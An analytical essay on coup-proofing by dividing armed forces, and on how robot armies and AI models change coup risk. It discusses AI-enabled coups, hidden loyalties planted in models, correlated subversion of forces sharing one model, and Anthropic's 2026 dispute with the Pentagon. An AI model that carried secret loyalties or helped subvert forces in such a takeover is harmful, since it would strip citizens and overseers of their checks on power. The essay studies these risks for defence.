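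Counterbalancing can also provoke the coups it is meant to prevent, and an earlier paper by De Bruin, summarized in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Presents on Coups and Civil War*, found that it frequently did. *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (De Bruin 2020) attributes this to resentment in the regular army. Her data run from 1960 to 2010 and, according to the New Books Network, cover 100 countries. Ghana's officers resented the guard regiment that President Kwame Nkrumah had built up with better pay and equipment, and they overthrew him in 1966. The guards at his residence fought back for several hours and lost.

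In such a case the army is like a declining country that prefers to fight now rather than later, because it will never be stronger relative to the new guard than on the day the ruler announces the guard.

A ruler's yearly risk of losing power to a coup is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. Suppose a ruler without a guard faces a 10% chance of an attempt each year, and half of all attempts succeed, so his risk is 5%. If a guard cuts the success rate to 20% but raises the chance of an attempt to 15%, his risk falls to 3%. If it raises the chance of an attempt to 30%, his risk rises to 6%. In both cases, the rest of the country lives through more coup attempts.

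These effects cannot be cleanly separated in real data, because the rulers who build guards are often those who already fear a coup. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, reaches a more skeptical conclusion than De Bruin. Coups became less frequent over that period, but long-serving rulers still ran a high risk of falling to one. On this account, coup-proofing delays a coup but does not make officers any less inclined to attempt one.

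Counterbalancing may also turn a quick coup into a long war. Powell (2017) points out that a leader who fears a coup is reluctant to send his most trusted forces away from the capital to fight rebels. He therefore expects coup-proofing to make civil conflict more likely mainly where the threat of a coup is high.

In Sudan, a counterweight to the army failed badly. In 2013 Omar al-Bashir turned militias from Darfur into the Rapid Support Forces, partly to protect himself from the army. In 2019 their commander joined the army in deposing him. The two forces carried out the 2021 coup together, fell out over plans to merge them, and went to war in April 2023. The war has driven more than ten million people from their homes.

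### What carries over to machines

If most coups fail because soldiers have reasons to resist them, much of the benefit of having several armed centres could disappear once robots replace the soldiers. A robot has no career to protect and no dislike of rival regiments. Whether it resists depends on who can give it orders and what its developers trained it to refuse.

Doubt about which side others will take would also matter less. In a human army, most officers try to end up on the winning side, so a coup can succeed with hardly a shot fired. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* quotes De Bruin as saying that plotters who have coordinated well enough in advance can just announce that they are in charge. A commander of robots would not have to wonder whether they would follow him. The commanders might make a deal beforehand, which is far easier for five people than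 for five hundred officers. Without a deal, if one commander moved against the others, the outcome would depend on whose machines were stronger, as in a war between countries.

Albrecht and Eibl (2018) argue that the best way to prevent a coup depends on who is plotting it, since senior officers and lower-ranking combat officers have different motives and opportunities. Automation would remove the combat officers. That would end plots from below, some of which have replaced terrible rulers, and leave only plots by people at the top.

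Robot forces would also be easier to reunite than human ones. Merging two human forces can take years and, as in Sudan, start a war. A ruler could merge two robot armies overnight by changing whose orders they accept, unless someone else controlled part of the system.

However, automation might make it easier to divide force peacefully in the first place. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) asks how dictators manage to split their forces when the army might retaliate, and builds on research suggesting that success depends on timing. If a country divided its robots before it had built many of them, no general would yet have a robot army to lose.

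Having separate commanders does not guarantee ordinary people anything. In the coalition model, a population with no power gets nothing, however evenly the commanders are matched.

### Safeguards against an AI-enabled coup

Rulers have usually divided armed force to protect themselves. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends safeguards that would also restrain heads of state and AI company executives. Governments would buy military AI from several independent providers and ensure that no one person directs enough of it to stage a coup. AI developers would write rules against helping with coups into their models' instructions and their government contracts. Models would have to follow the law, and those that do AI research would refuse to insert secret loyalties.

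The rule about control is hard to apply to a head of state. Suppose the American army divided its robots among five generals. None of them could seize power alone, but the president could still give orders to all five. Restraining him would require a second approval, perhaps from Congress or a court, before anyone could use the robots at home. The limit on how many robots each commander controls would also have to be low, since a small force can take a capital if the others don't intervene.

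Robots that refuse unlawful orders would replace the check that human soldiers provide, but they would need to know which orders were unlawful. When Truman seized the steel mills in April 1952, he believed it was legal, and the Supreme Court did not rule otherwise until about eight weeks later. A robot that obeyed until a court ruled would have helped him take the mills, and one that refused whenever the law was in doubt would be useless in many emergencies. Developers could avoid part of this problem with a short list of acts that no commander may order, such as arresting legislators to stop a vote.

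The refusals also have to survive attempts to remove them. Forethought recommends that several independent groups try to make the models break their rules, and that auditors search the models, their training data and their training code for hidden loyalties. Security at the companies should stop even senior executives from getting a version without the guardrails.

Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. It replies that removing some of them, such as government oversight and technically enforced terms of service, requires more than one party's consent. It also argues that even powerful people have good reason to support the protections while nobody knows who would benefit from a coup. This is a strong argument for acting early, but it will not persuade anyone who has become confident of winning.

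### Forces that fail together

Dividing an army protects a country only if whatever subverts one part doesn't also subvert the others. Suppose an enemy or a disloyal executive has a 10% chance of subverting each of two robot forces. If these chances are independent, the probability of losing both forces is $0.1\times0.1=0.01$. If both forces run on the same model, and any flaw that lets an attacker take over one also lets them take over the other, the probability is 0.1, which is ten times as high.

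The table extends this to five forces of equal strength.

| | At least one subverted | More than half subverted | All subverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One force** | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| **Two independent forces** | 19% | 1% | 1% |
| **Five independent forces** | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| **Any number with the same flaw** | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Even if the forces are truly independent, a country with five of them is four times as likely to have at least one rogue army as a country with one, although the loyal forces can usually outnumber it. That added risk is worth taking if the loyal forces defeat the rogue quickly, but not if the fighting becomes a civil war like Sudan's.

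Most real cases would fall between full independence and a completely shared flaw. Let $c$ be the chance that something subverts both of two forces at once, and $r$ the chance that each falls separately if this does not happen. The chance of losing both is

$$c+(1-c)\,r^2.$$

Suppose each force still has a 10% chance of falling overall, and $c$ is the chance that a shared weakness brings them all down at once. If $c$ is only 1%, the chance of losing both forces is about 1.8%, compared with 1% if they were independent. If $c$ is 5%, it is about 5.3%, and adding three more forces with the same weakness would lower the chance of losing all five only to 5%. Beyond the first few forces, a government would do better to spend its money on making them different from one another than on adding more.

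Making programs that fail independently is hard even for people who try. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a simple missile-defense program. In a million tests, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, because the students had made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

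AI companies have much more in common than those students. Many use chips from the same factories in Taiwan, the same open-source software and much of the same text from the internet. Some train their models on the output of other companies' models. Forethought notes that an entire AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting otherwise unrelated airlines, banks and hospitals.

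A government could reduce the overlap by requiring its forces to use models from different developers, trained on different data and running on different chips. It could also keep one force human. Human guards would probably lose an open battle against robots, but no software flaw could turn them all at once, and they could hold the buildings where commanders control the robots. This would be one of the few military reasons to keep ordinary people armed once robots were better soldiers.

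### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Companies without armies could still be counterweights to a government if its armed forces depended on their AI models. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department tested how much power such dependence gives companies.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that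 existing law did not address.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The court remarked that using the Act would have meant calling the company essential to national security rather than a threat to it.

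Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth said no military contractor could do any business with it. The Pentagon formally designated the company on March 3 under two laws. The next day Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued in two courts because the two laws at issue have separate routes for appeals. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had illegally punished the company for criticizing the government and had denied the company a hearing beforehand. She also found that the government had misused the law at issue in her case, a law about sabotage by "an adversary".

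On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) to uphold the exclusion under the other law, which covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority counted training a model to refuse certain tasks as manipulation. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but thought the law was about what a supplier does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

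The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, but the ruling does not bar other agencies from using Claude. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the judges had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case because the court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

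### How much a supplier's refusal is worth

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that once Anthropic had delivered a model, the company could not see the Pentagon's requests to Claude, change the model or shut it down. The limits on military use existed only in the contract, so they depended on the Pentagon's willingness to honour it and judges' ability to enforce it. The refusals that Anthropic had trained into Claude did not need a judge to enforce them. The D.C. Circuit noted that they had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. But in the one incident that the California ruling describes in detail, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem.

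Anthropic could still refuse to supply its next model. This threat is only as strong as that model's lead over the best one from a supplier willing to accept the government's terms. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A company that was years ahead could bargain much harder. Even a smaller lead may have helped Anthropic, since news reports in April indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

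Having several suppliers can therefore weaken the restraint that each one provides. Suppose every supplier has an independent 80% chance of refusing to help with some abuse. A government with one supplier has a 20% chance of getting help. With three interchangeable suppliers, it needs only one to agree, and its chance rises to

$$1-0.8^3\approx 49\%.$$

If each supplier instead runs a separate third of the army, and the abuse requires all three, the government succeeds with probability $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. Forethought's recommendation to buy from several providers protects the public only if the government cannot replace a supplier that refuses.

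Some of the resistance also came from people whom automation might replace. Employees of OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's competitors, filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic. An AI company without human engineers would have no engineers who could object in this way.

The appeals court's reasoning could also make it risky for suppliers to build models that refuse unlawful orders. The Pentagon wanted Claude only for lawful purposes, so it might accept a model that refused orders everyone agreed were illegal. But a would-be dictator would insist that his orders were lawful. If his defense secretary believed him, or pretended to, the secretary could argue that the supplier had manipulated its product and exclude the supplier from military work.

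### Who checks the companies

Letting a private company decide how an army may fight is hard to defend in a democracy. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut his funding, but neither can dismiss Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Another executive might use the same power to protect a coup, for example by denying the company's AI to units resisting it.

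The Pentagon claimed to fear something like this. In a memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, but the government later backed away from the claim that the company had such access. Because Anthropic could not reach into the Pentagon's systems, it was a weak check on the government, but it also could not take control of those systems.

Refusing to take part in something is also different from controlling it. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it switch suppliers, much as a conscientious objector would. The distinction is less clear if, as Michael stated under oath, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had wanted any role in operations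 beyond its usage policy, but a general who had to phone it during an attack would reasonably feel that it had an operational role.

Like company executives, the soldiers who refused to fire on crowds in the past were unelected. Their refusals worked because many of them made the same choice, and no single private could decide the outcome. When a company refuses, a few executives decide for every copy of the model, and they may have commercial reasons they do not mention.

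Congress could make such refusals more legitimate by writing the limits into law for every supplier of military AI. A government could then no longer get around the limits by changing suppliers, and no executive could set them alone. But every force would follow the same rules, so all of them would share any loophole in the law.
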